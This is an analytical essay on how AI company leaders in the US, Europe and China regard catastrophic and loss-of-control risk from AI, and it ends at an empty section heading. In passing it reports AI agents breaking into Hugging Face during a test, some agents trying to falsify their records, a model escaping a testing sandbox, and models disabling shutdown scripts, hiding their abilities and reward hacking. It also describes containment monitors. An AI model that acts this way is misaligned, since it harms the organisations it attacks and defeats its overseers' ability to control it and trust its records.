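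In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models were 18 to 40 times as likely as leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells safety products, so it has an interest in alarming results, and an answer that sounds dangerous may not help an attacker much. But Mistral has not published evidence detailed enough to show how dangerous the models are.

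Mensch told the inquiry in 2026 that Mistral had a team dedicated to security and safety. He said the issue became serious once models could take irreversible actions, and that the company works to improve the security of the code its models write and gives customers tools to check what their applications do. He does not see military uses as Mistral's responsibility. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He had told the inquiry that a company lacks the democratic legitimacy to dictate to an army. His position is consistent with leaving uses to the law, but it gives the public even more reason to want a model's maker to test it well.

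### The charge of negligence

After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Mistral said the risks had been clear for months and accused unnamed incumbents of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also wanted to accelerate, but he endorsed Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies.

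Mensch went further in a CNBC interview on September 29, saying the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models got into real organizations' systems during a test. Mensch said companies need systems that can contain agents, because agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect." Mistral sells this kind of monitoring, so it would benefit if companies followed his advice.

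He is right to ask for better containment. But the companies he accuses disclosed these failures themselves, which weighs against the idea that they were covering up negligence, and a careless company can still be right about the danger. His remark about unexpected behavior also differs sharply from his 2023 comparison with C, since a programming language doesn't act by itself.

Mistral has no plans to slow down. Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would close the gap "very significantly." In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). A slowdown that froze every company's position would hurt Mistral most, but one that applied only to the leaders would help it catch up.

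In the CNBC interview, Mensch accepts that agents can do harm nobody intended, but he describes this as bad management and doubts that slowing down is the remedy, preferring better practice. This is milder than his "science fiction" remark seven months earlier, which fell somewhere between denying the risk and deferring concern about it, though he has not withdrawn that remark. His newer position also weakens his old case against regulating models, because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, which a law covering only uses would hardly have reached.

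## Big-tech executives who accept AI risks but reject predictions of doom

Arthur Mensch's charge that his American competitors had been negligent resembles what Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been saying all that September. Huang thinks AI companies must hold back products they can't control and that predicting human extinction is irresponsible. The heads of Microsoft, Google and Amazon are less combative. They are all optimistic, but they disagree with one another more than that suggests.

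### What Huang's "0% chance" covers

CBS News interviewed Huang ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and that there was a "0% chance" of it. The year 2030 matters because Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who expects a disaster in the 2040s could nearly agree with Huang about 2030. But in July Huang had also told Axios, without specifying a date, that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense."

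Taken literally, zero is a strange number to choose because no evidence can ever raise it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone sees evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Under Bayes' theorem, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Huang probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about. But when rounded to the nearest percent, 0% includes any chance below 1 in 200, and a risk of extinction close to 1 in 200 would be appalling.

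Huang also couldn't establish from experience that the risk is below even 1 in 200. If something hasn't failed in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 200 would therefore take about 600 trials, and there is only one world. Huang's number has to rest on an argument about what AI can do by 2030. There is a decent one, since killing everyone is very hard and AI still depends on people to run its power plants and chip factories. That makes a low number for 2030 reasonable, but not zero, and the argument gets weaker for later dates.

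Huang holds other people's estimates to a stricter standard than his own. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports his complaint that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of at least 10% is "not grounded on science." Hinton more or less agrees and has called such estimates wild guesses, but Huang's estimate of 0% is no better grounded.

Huang also says that doomers have a "horrible" track record, citing Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. That was a bad forecast, and it is some evidence that Hinton overestimates the speed of change. Failed predictions of extinction are weaker evidence, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Huang makes bold forecasts himself. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he said in the same interview that the computing power the world needs might grow a billionfold.

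### Cars and actual harm

At a G20 event in September, Huang argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm." He compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.

American cars did become much safer, with deaths falling from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. But more than a million Americans had died on the roads before Congress passed the first major federal law on car safety in 1966, even though Volvo had been fitting modern three-point seat belts since 1959. *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an alarming book by the lawyer Ralph Nader, helped persuade Congress to act. Society could survive the delay because each crash killed only a few people. The history therefore supports Huang's claim that technology can become safer as it develops, but it gives little support for waiting until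 harm occurs.

Hypothetical harms can also become actual ones. A swarm of AI agents breaking into an outside company was still hypothetical in June 2026, but it happened in July. Huang has a point that rules for imagined dangers can be badly aimed, but governments often require precautions before anyone gets hurt. Drug companies, for example, have to test a new medicine before they sell it.

### When Huang would shut down a lab

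Huang calls safety "paramount." He told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." In a New York Times interview published on September 23, Ezra Klein pressed him on what this means in practice. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang answered that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face revealed two engineering problems. One was containment, or isolating agents properly during tests. The other was alignment, by which he meant giving software rules about what it may not do in pursuit of a goal.

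In *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a commentary published with a Chinese translation of the interview, 冷眸 (2026) concludes that Huang doesn't deny the risks but objects to mystifying them. That is a fair description of much of the interview. Huang views AI as software with an objective and no will of its own, which is close to Yann LeCun's view. But Stuart Russell's coffee robot has no will of its own either, and it still has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off.

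Huang then conceded that if labs claim their experiments will inevitably escape and damage the world, "we have to shut the labs down" because "the cost to humanity" would be too great (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026)). Shutting labs down is more drastic than the slowdown Dario Amodei requested. The two men disagree mainly about whether the condition is true. Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If nobody finds one, Huang's rule seems to require closing the labs before they build superintelligence.

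The rule is weak because it relies on a lab to know, and admit, that it has lost control. Klein asked about competitive pressure, citing the letter from employees who want tools for pacing AI development. Huang replied, "These are companies with agency," and said nobody is forcing them to launch untested products. A lab can hold back a model, as he says, but it bears the losses from its delay while the whole world shares the benefit, so labs may delay too little. A rule about products also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test, although better containment might have.

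Some writers see Huang's position as hardening. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts his earlier advice that companies should pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control with his later call to go as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else." The two statements are compatible if he wants each company to set its own speed. He rejects a *coordinated* slowdown, and told Klein it was new to him to hear a company say it needed exemptions from competition and liability rules before it could control its own speed.

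He prefers existing law, supplemented by third-party auditors. But existing law includes antitrust law, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow down. If the plaintiffs win, existing law could make it harder for labs to act together even when they all think they should.

Huang said Nvidia devotes about 80% of its effort to verification and 20% to design, while most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the labs' split to reverse, with 80% going to safety and evaluation. If a lab's total effort stayed the same, its capability work would fall by three-quarters, from 80 units to 20. To avoid any cut, the lab would have to increase its safety and evaluation work 16-fold, from 20 units to 320. Huang predicts that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, which would not be enough on its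 own. His proposal could therefore slow AI progress more than many proposals he dislikes, unless budgets keep growing very fast.

Chip designers can also write down what a circuit should output and check whether it does, whereas nobody has a complete specification of good behavior for a general-purpose AI agent.

### Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform

Nvidia responded to the Hugging Face attack with products. Within weeks it formed the Open Secure AI Alliance with companies including Dell, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face itself to develop security tools and safety protocols, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026). On September 28 it released the Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two main parts:

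- *OpenShell* is open-source software that runs each agent in an isolated environment and limits its access to files, tools, networks and credentials.
- *Sentry* is a separate monitor that runs on Nvidia's data processing units. It watches what agents do and is meant to quarantine any that try to cross their boundaries.

Nvidia says its new platform can quarantine rogue AI agents in milliseconds (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*). "From what we know," said Justin Boitano, who runs Nvidia's enterprise AI business, the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if labs had been using it for model evaluation early on. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, according to TechSpot. Nvidia says more than 100 organizations were using the platform at launch, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

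Boitano's claim is plausible, because strict limits on network access would probably have blocked some of the steps OpenAI's agents took. Running the monitor separately from the agents also makes sense, since some of them looked for ways to falsify their records. But OpenAI's existing monitoring system wasn't running during the attack, and the company thinks it would also have caught the attack early if it had been switched on.

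Boitano also said developers can "formally verify an agent has enough authority to do its job and no more." Formal verification can prove that software follows a written policy, but someone still has to write the policy. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, identified this step as an unsolved problem. In Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026), he called the platform a "step in the right direction" but said giving an agent the minimum access it needs is tricky. A hacking test is especially awkward because the agent must be free to attack one target and nothing else. Fernandes also wants companies to keep investing in alignment, so he treats containment as a complement to it.

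The platform addresses agents that someone is trying to contain. It does much less about a criminal who downloads an open model and doesn't want to limit it, or about people who give an agent too much authority.

Huang's emphasis on guardrails dates back to at least 2023. That April, Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, software for keeping chatbots on topic and away from unsafe applications, and in September it joined the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments. The main changes since then are that AI systems have become more powerful and that Huang talks more harshly about people who fear them.

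### Microsoft's three positions

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." He imagined eight billion people living in abundance and was more troubled by how late the industrial revolution had reached India, where he grew up. He discussed AGI's benefits but not whether people could control it.

Nadella's later remarks better explain why he isn't worried. At Davos in January 2024, he said the world would no longer put up with companies that hadn't thought through safety, trust and equity. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, he argued that the law would limit how fast AI spreads, because somebody has to take legal responsibility for what a system does. In January 2026, he warned that the industry would lose "social permission" to use so much energy if AI didn't produce wide benefits.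 He thus expects courts and public opinion to restrain companies. Those restraints work for products a company wants to sell, but they are less useful against an agent that escapes from an internal test, or one whose operator can't be sued because nobody knows who it is.

Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, is much more worried, but his statements are hard to reconcile. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Less than four months later, he told MIT Technology Review that the debate about existential risk was a "completely bonkers distraction" from practical issues such as privacy and bias. (Huang also calls such fears a "distraction," according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* [Ruberry, 2026].) Yet Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, published the same month, argued that containing AI and synthetic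 biology was essential and extremely difficult.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence," which he described as very advanced AI that stays within limits and always serves people. He gave medical diagnosis as a field where it could far exceed human experts. In his essay on the plan, he admitted that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people would control a system that kept getting smarter. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue developing a system "that has the potential to run away from us."

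This commitment is stronger than Huang's because potential danger is enough to trigger it. It is also vague, because almost any highly capable agent has some potential to escape and Suleyman didn't specify a test for when Microsoft would stop. A specialized medical system may well be safer than a general one, but "humanist" describes a goal, and researchers still have to find a design that achieves it.

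In May 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed licenses for developers of the most capable models and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids. That November he told reporters that there was "absolutely no probability" of AI more powerful than people within 12 months and that it might take many decades. His forecast resembles Huang's forecast of zero probability but was much less likely to be wrong, because it covered one year instead of four. Smith still concluded that "the time to focus on safety is now," so a confident short-term forecast doesn't have to lead to dismissing the warnings.

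By May 2025 Smith was telling senators that the race with China would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. This was mostly a change of emphasis, since he has not renounced safety rules and took part in the talks behind the Paris Call in November 2026, which covers loss of control. The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in his 2023 plan, because the agents controlled no infrastructure until they broke in.

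### Google and Amazon

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that AI could be very harmful if companies deployed it wrongly, that nobody had all the answers yet, and that this kept him up at night. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in June 2025 about the probability of doom, Pichai gave no number. He said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because he expected all of humanity to eventually unite to prevent the danger if it grew.

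Google is also one of the companies in the antitrust suit over slowing AI development, which suggests that its leaders were at least willing to discuss its pace in 2026. The suit is weak evidence of Pichai's own views.

Andy Jassy of Amazon has said much less about catastrophe. In his April 2023 letter to shareholders, he called generative AI "a big deal for customers, our shareholders, and Amazon." In June 2025 he told employees that AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Both statements are about business, but Amazon also published a framework in February 2025 that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company therefore formally recognizes severe risks, though that doesn't establish what Jassy believes.

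| Executive | Closest kind of skepticism | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Denial of extinction, redescription of rogue agents, and remedy skepticism about new rules and a coordinated slowdown | His only number stops at 2030, and he would close labs that can't contain their experiments |
| Nadella | Redescription | He talks about benefits and public consent, and rarely about loss of control |
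| Suleyman | Redescription in 2023; hardly a skeptic by late 2025 | He signed the extinction statement and called the subject a distraction in the same year |
| Smith | Partial deferral in 2023 | He thought powerful AI was distant but wanted safety rules immediately |
| Pichai | Redescription | He calls the risk high and relies on a response that hasn't happened yet |
| Jassy | Unclear | He has said too little |

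### Whether society will respond in time

Pichai is the most explicit in arguing that the more dangerous AI looks, the harder people will work to make it safe, so the final risk will be much lower than the underlying risk. Nadella's remarks about public consent suggest a similar view.

The argument is coherent, but its low estimate of the final risk is correct only if enough people take the high underlying risk seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% if nobody does anything special and that a determined response would remove 95% of it, leaving 1%. If leaders announce the 1% and everybody relaxes, the response never happens and the risk goes back to 20%. Pichai's version allows for this because he says openly that the underlying risk is high. Huang's doesn't, since he tells the public that the danger is zero and that those who raise the alarm are irresponsible.

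Governments have responded well to some early warnings and poorly to others. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most such uses in 1978, when the harm was still largely theoretical and seven years before scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed on a treaty in 1987. Warnings about climate change have also been clear for decades, but emissions have continued to rise, partly because cutting them costs powerful industries a lot of money, as restricting AI would.

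Nvidia released its platform about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, while more than four years passed between the first draft of the EU's AI Act and its first duties for general-purpose models. If dangerous abilities improve substantially every few months, companies may be able to respond in time while governments can't. Waiting for visible danger before responding also fails if the first clear sign is a system that people can no longer stop.

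The danger has already become more visible. Bomey reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping sandboxes. Some of the people closest to those incidents responded by calling for a slowdown. Their call looks a lot like the social response Pichai predicted, but Huang treats it as fearmongering.

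### Whether alarm does harm

Huang told Klein that being an alarmist doesn't mean "you're doing a social good." He has also warned that the United States could hurt itself by letting "science fiction" drive policy. Both points deserve some weight, because exaggerated fear can delay useful technology and repeated false alarms can make people ignore a real one. Anyone who gives the public a frightening number should explain how uncertain it is.

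But Huang's example is that young people might skip college because they fear AI will take their jobs. That fear comes from job forecasts, which executives who have never predicted extinction also make. Jassy's memo about a smaller workforce could discourage a student at least as much as Hinton's estimate. To show that warnings about extinction do more harm than good, Huang would have to weigh the harm against the safety work they encourage, including the shift toward verification that he himself wants.

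## What the leaders of Chinese AI labs say and do about extreme risks

Sundar Pichai expects humanity to unite against the dangers of AI if they grow. That would have to include China, where several companies are only months behind the leading American ones and publish the weights of their best models. When Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering," according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an article from a US think tank. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) reported that Chinese developers regard the American alarm as hypocrisy and the fear of losing control as a purely American problem.

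Outsiders who say that Chinese labs don't care about catastrophic risk often group together company leaders who have played down the danger, leaders who have said little about it, and scientists who are worried about it but don't run companies.

### Leaders who play down the danger

Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, has come closest to openly dismissing extreme risks. At a forum in Beijing in May 2023, he said the greatest threat to humanity was a halt to innovation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. A year later, he told a conference in Paris that human-level AI was more than ten years away and that his fear was that the technology was improving too slowly. He was deferring the question of risk, since he gave a timeline but no reason why such AI would be safe. Both remarks are old, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks now.

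Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes AI chips and trains its own models, suggested in September 2026 that American labs have so much computing power that they perceive risks Chinese developers can't. He concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Xu also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees with the premise, saying that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster.

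The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Developers can learn about a danger from people who have already run into it, and OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents attacked Hugging Face. At least one Chinese model had also already shown the kind of behavior Xu described. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Xu's company would also sell more chips if Chinese labs sped up.

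Even if Xu is right that Chinese labs can't see the danger yet, they probably won't have to wait long. If the gap of four to seven months that the British institute measured holds, open Chinese models should match the hacking ability of July's leading American models by February 2027. (Matching the unreleased model that did most of the hacking could take longer.)

### DeepSeek and Alibaba on superintelligence

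Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. In July 2026 a transcript spread on WeChat that seems to record him talking to investors on May 20. The Chinese business site Huxiu published it with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Speech-recognition software produced the text, AI tidied it up, and nothing marks who is speaking, so quotations from it may be inaccurate or misattributed.

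In the transcript, Liang describes a staircase to AGI, with DeepSeek now on the step of building agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning over a long period as a person does. He says such a model could do everything people can, including developing its own next version. The last step is robots. He calls the self-improving step a singularity but expects it to be gradual and perhaps long, according to iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of highlights. He also hopes DeepSeek's next model will help the company's staff do their work.

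The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) highlighted Liang's remark that even the company's most advanced models may stay open. He said he saw no benefit in closing them. In the remarks iFeng selected, his only worry about outsiders running DeepSeek's models is that they will set them up badly and get worse results or higher costs.

These two plans fit together poorly. If self-improvement is gradual, people have time to notice that something is going wrong, which is a real reason to be less afraid. But a lab can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, even if it notices a problem.

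Liang also talks a great deal about restraint, a word that Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, finds unusual in a technology founder. Liang means restraint about profit, which doesn't imply restraint about capabilities. DeepSeek prices its service to recover its hardware costs in ten months, although he thinks it could charge twice as much without losing many customers.

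iFeng's highlights contain nothing about catastrophic risk. That is weak evidence of what Liang believes, because the full transcript has about 30,000 characters and his audience had come to hear about money, chips and plans. One of his colleagues has been gloomier in public. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He thought AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should act as society's defenders. His concern was upheaval, and he did not predict extinction.

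Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made superintelligence a company goal in 2025 and described AI that improves itself as the last stage before it. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that on September 22, 2026, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Wu predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work. He put their present share of all thinking below 3%.

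If machines did 999 of every 1,000 units of thinking, people could check very little of it. Wu ended his speech by saying, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become." That is true of a tool people control, but the dispute is about whether they would still control it. Wu himself asked in 2025 how people would get along with an AI that surpassed them, and said he was optimistic and expected a new kind of collaboration. He mentions no risks in Yicai's account of the 2026 speech, though a news summary could easily have left them out.

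Liang and Wu are both planning for AGI, which at least makes it hard to maintain that China is not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming). Several AI experts long insisted that it was not, as Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI*.

Yan Junjie, who runs MiniMax, has a view closer to Mark Zuckerberg's. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that no single company would monopolize AI, partly because developers align their models to different goals. Like Zuckerberg's, his argument is about who will hold power and doesn't cover whether people can control the systems.

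### Scientists who don't run companies

Some Chinese scientists are much more direct. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He said people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. Zeng signed the 2023 extinction statement, as did Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who was president of Baidu until 2019.

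Zhang Hongjiang, a venture capital investor who once ran the software company Kingsoft, told Yicai in September 2026 that investment in controlling AI was far from adequate. He wanted the field to "focus more energy and resources on testing" instead of pushing the limits of what models can do (Yicai Global, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026).

These scientists don't speak for Baidu or DeepSeek, so their concern can't show that Chinese labs are worried. It does show that people in China can discuss extinction publicly and keep prominent positions. Some of those who worry also have official influence. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group whose vice-chairs include an official from a police research institute. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance," Concordia AI's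 *AI Safety in China #26* reports. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organization that works on AI safety.)

### What Chinese companies have promised

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the original signers of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Signers agreed to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The Chinese startups MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments, but that compliance was patchy worldwide.

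Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, made separate promises in December 2024 through a national industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, be more open about safety, and support research on frontier risks. This pledge has broader support than the Seoul one but requires less, because it includes no threshold at which a company must stop.

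Companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The renewed pledge put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. DeepSeek's reason is unknown, and it had not publicly withdrawn its first pledge.

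The most detailed Chinese plan for extreme risks is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets two kinds of threshold. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a red line means the risk is unacceptable. The laboratory then tested recent models for abilities such as hacking, deception and copying themselves. None crossed a red line, but several crossed yellow lines, especially for persuasion. The framework closely resembles those of American labs, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

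### What they publish about testing

DeepSeek's best-known safety evaluation accompanied its paper on the R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. The company rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model, and higher when a separate filter screened the conversation. It warned that people could get dangerous instructions by bypassing the safeguards, or retrain the open model to weaken them. The company was unusually frank, but its evaluation mostly measured harmful answers and didn't show whether the model could carry out a long cyberattack or escape supervision.

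Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly also tests for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. If so, the company takes these risks seriously enough to measure them, and outsiders who look only at its publications will underestimate its effort. They also can't check whether the tests are good.

Some recent releases suggest more caution. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in the autumn of 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and that DeepSeek had taken steps against reward hacking, in which agents cheat to get a high score. DeepSeek is therefore working on one of the causes of the Hugging Face attack, whether or not anyone there sees it as a step toward catastrophe. The curbs on Kimi may not work on downloaded copies.

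Much of the other evidence comes from government and independent testers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can register for another round of state-backed tests. Concordia AI also monitors models from several countries, and reported in May 2026 that their safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control was not, so the weakness may not be unique to China.

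### What the content rules make companies do

Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. An official technical standard spells out what the company must test:

- It assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk.
- People review the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable.
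- On a separate set of questions the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- On a set it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values," such as incitement to overthrow the political system. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that a substantial part of these tests measures agreement with the Communist Party's idea of safety. A lab could do very well on all four requirements without learning whether its model can escape a sandbox.

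Companies have strong reasons to put these tests first. Lee argues that distant catastrophic risks are hard to prioritize when a politically sensitive answer can jeopardize a developer's future business. Some of the work may also help reduce catastrophic risks, since a team that can make a model refuse political questions can also make it refuse questions about pathogens. But the 2023 rules don't apply to research that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

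Even a company's "safety" department may be mostly about something else. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly put a new AI data and safety department on the same level as its main product divisions. The work that TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists is collecting, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. (The Chinese word *anquan* also means both safety and security, so translations can make a department or policy sound more concerned with runaway AI than it is.)

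Regulators have begun to address agents more directly. Guidelines from May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behavior by agents. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

### Loss of control in national policy

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, has published three versions of a safety framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. Each has treated loss of control as a more immediate problem than the one before:

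| Version | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| September 2026 | AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement; models have disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities and broken into real systems |

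TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also calls for shared international norms on catastrophic risks. It notes that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. The government issued this version on September 14, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). President Trump called fear of AI a hoax the same day. At least in its published policy, the Chinese government took loss of control more seriously than the White House did.

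But the framework is guidance, and its stated first priority is promoting innovation. Other officials rank the danger lower. The day before the framework's release, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks that began with deepfakes and foreign influence operations. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the essay didn't mention human extinction. The think tank that tested coding models, which is close to the state, also defers the risk. It accepts that AGI could escape control, but gives this medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term.

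Beijing's tolerance of open models is further evidence of this. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. But the government may later introduce stricter rules for some models than for others, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

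In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither country agreed to slow AI development. Xi Jinping said during the visit that AI must stay under human control, which raises Lee's question, "whose control?" Xi's statement is consistent with wanting the Party to command AI or with fearing that AI will escape everyone's control.

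Chinese opposition to Amodei's proposal is also partly about who made it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A country can fear losing control of AI and still reject a pause that would keep it in second place.

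### Reading silence as belief

Based on the public record, Chinese labs have published less about extreme risks than the leading American ones, but the record doesn't show that their leaders think the danger is imaginary. Li and Xu, the two most dismissive leaders, argued about timing and speed.

Silence would be good evidence of indifference only if worried leaders usually spoke up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese chief executive who isn't worried has a 95% chance of saying nothing, and one who is worried has an 80% chance, because speaking up would be risky. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the executive wasn't worried, and then heard nothing, should raise that estimate only to 54%. If worried executives stayed silent only 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to 76%.

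A worried leader might say nothing out of political caution. After the foreign ministry had dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, a founder who endorsed one would have been contradicting the government. But caution explains only part of such silence, because Xi himself talks about human control and scientists have discussed extinction for years. A chief executive could safely publish test results without endorsing a pause.

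Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what leading American labs have, and couldn't train a model as large as the biggest American ones. That may well explain why his company has encountered fewer dangers, but it does little to explain the lack of published hacking tests, since one long run of the British institute's simulated attack cost just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Tests for biological weapons are harder to arrange because they need scarce experts.

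A focus on catching up probably explains more. A lab that is behind has less reason to fear its own models, and the time its staff spend on safety gives the leading labs a chance to pull further ahead. If this is the main reason, Chinese companies will probably publish more about dangerous abilities as they approach the frontier. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is a small sign that this may be happening. If they catch up and still publish little, indifference or secrecy will become the more likely explanation.

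Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is private. DeepSeek could publish its frontier-risk tests, including any it ran before releasing V4, and Z.ai could publish the thresholds it promised in Seoul. Companies may also be telling regulators things they don't tell the public. An insider's account of a Chinese lab, like the one Jacob Coxon gave of Anthropic, would also help, especially if it described what the leaders decided when someone wanted to delay a release.

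## When AI safety means product safety and user trust

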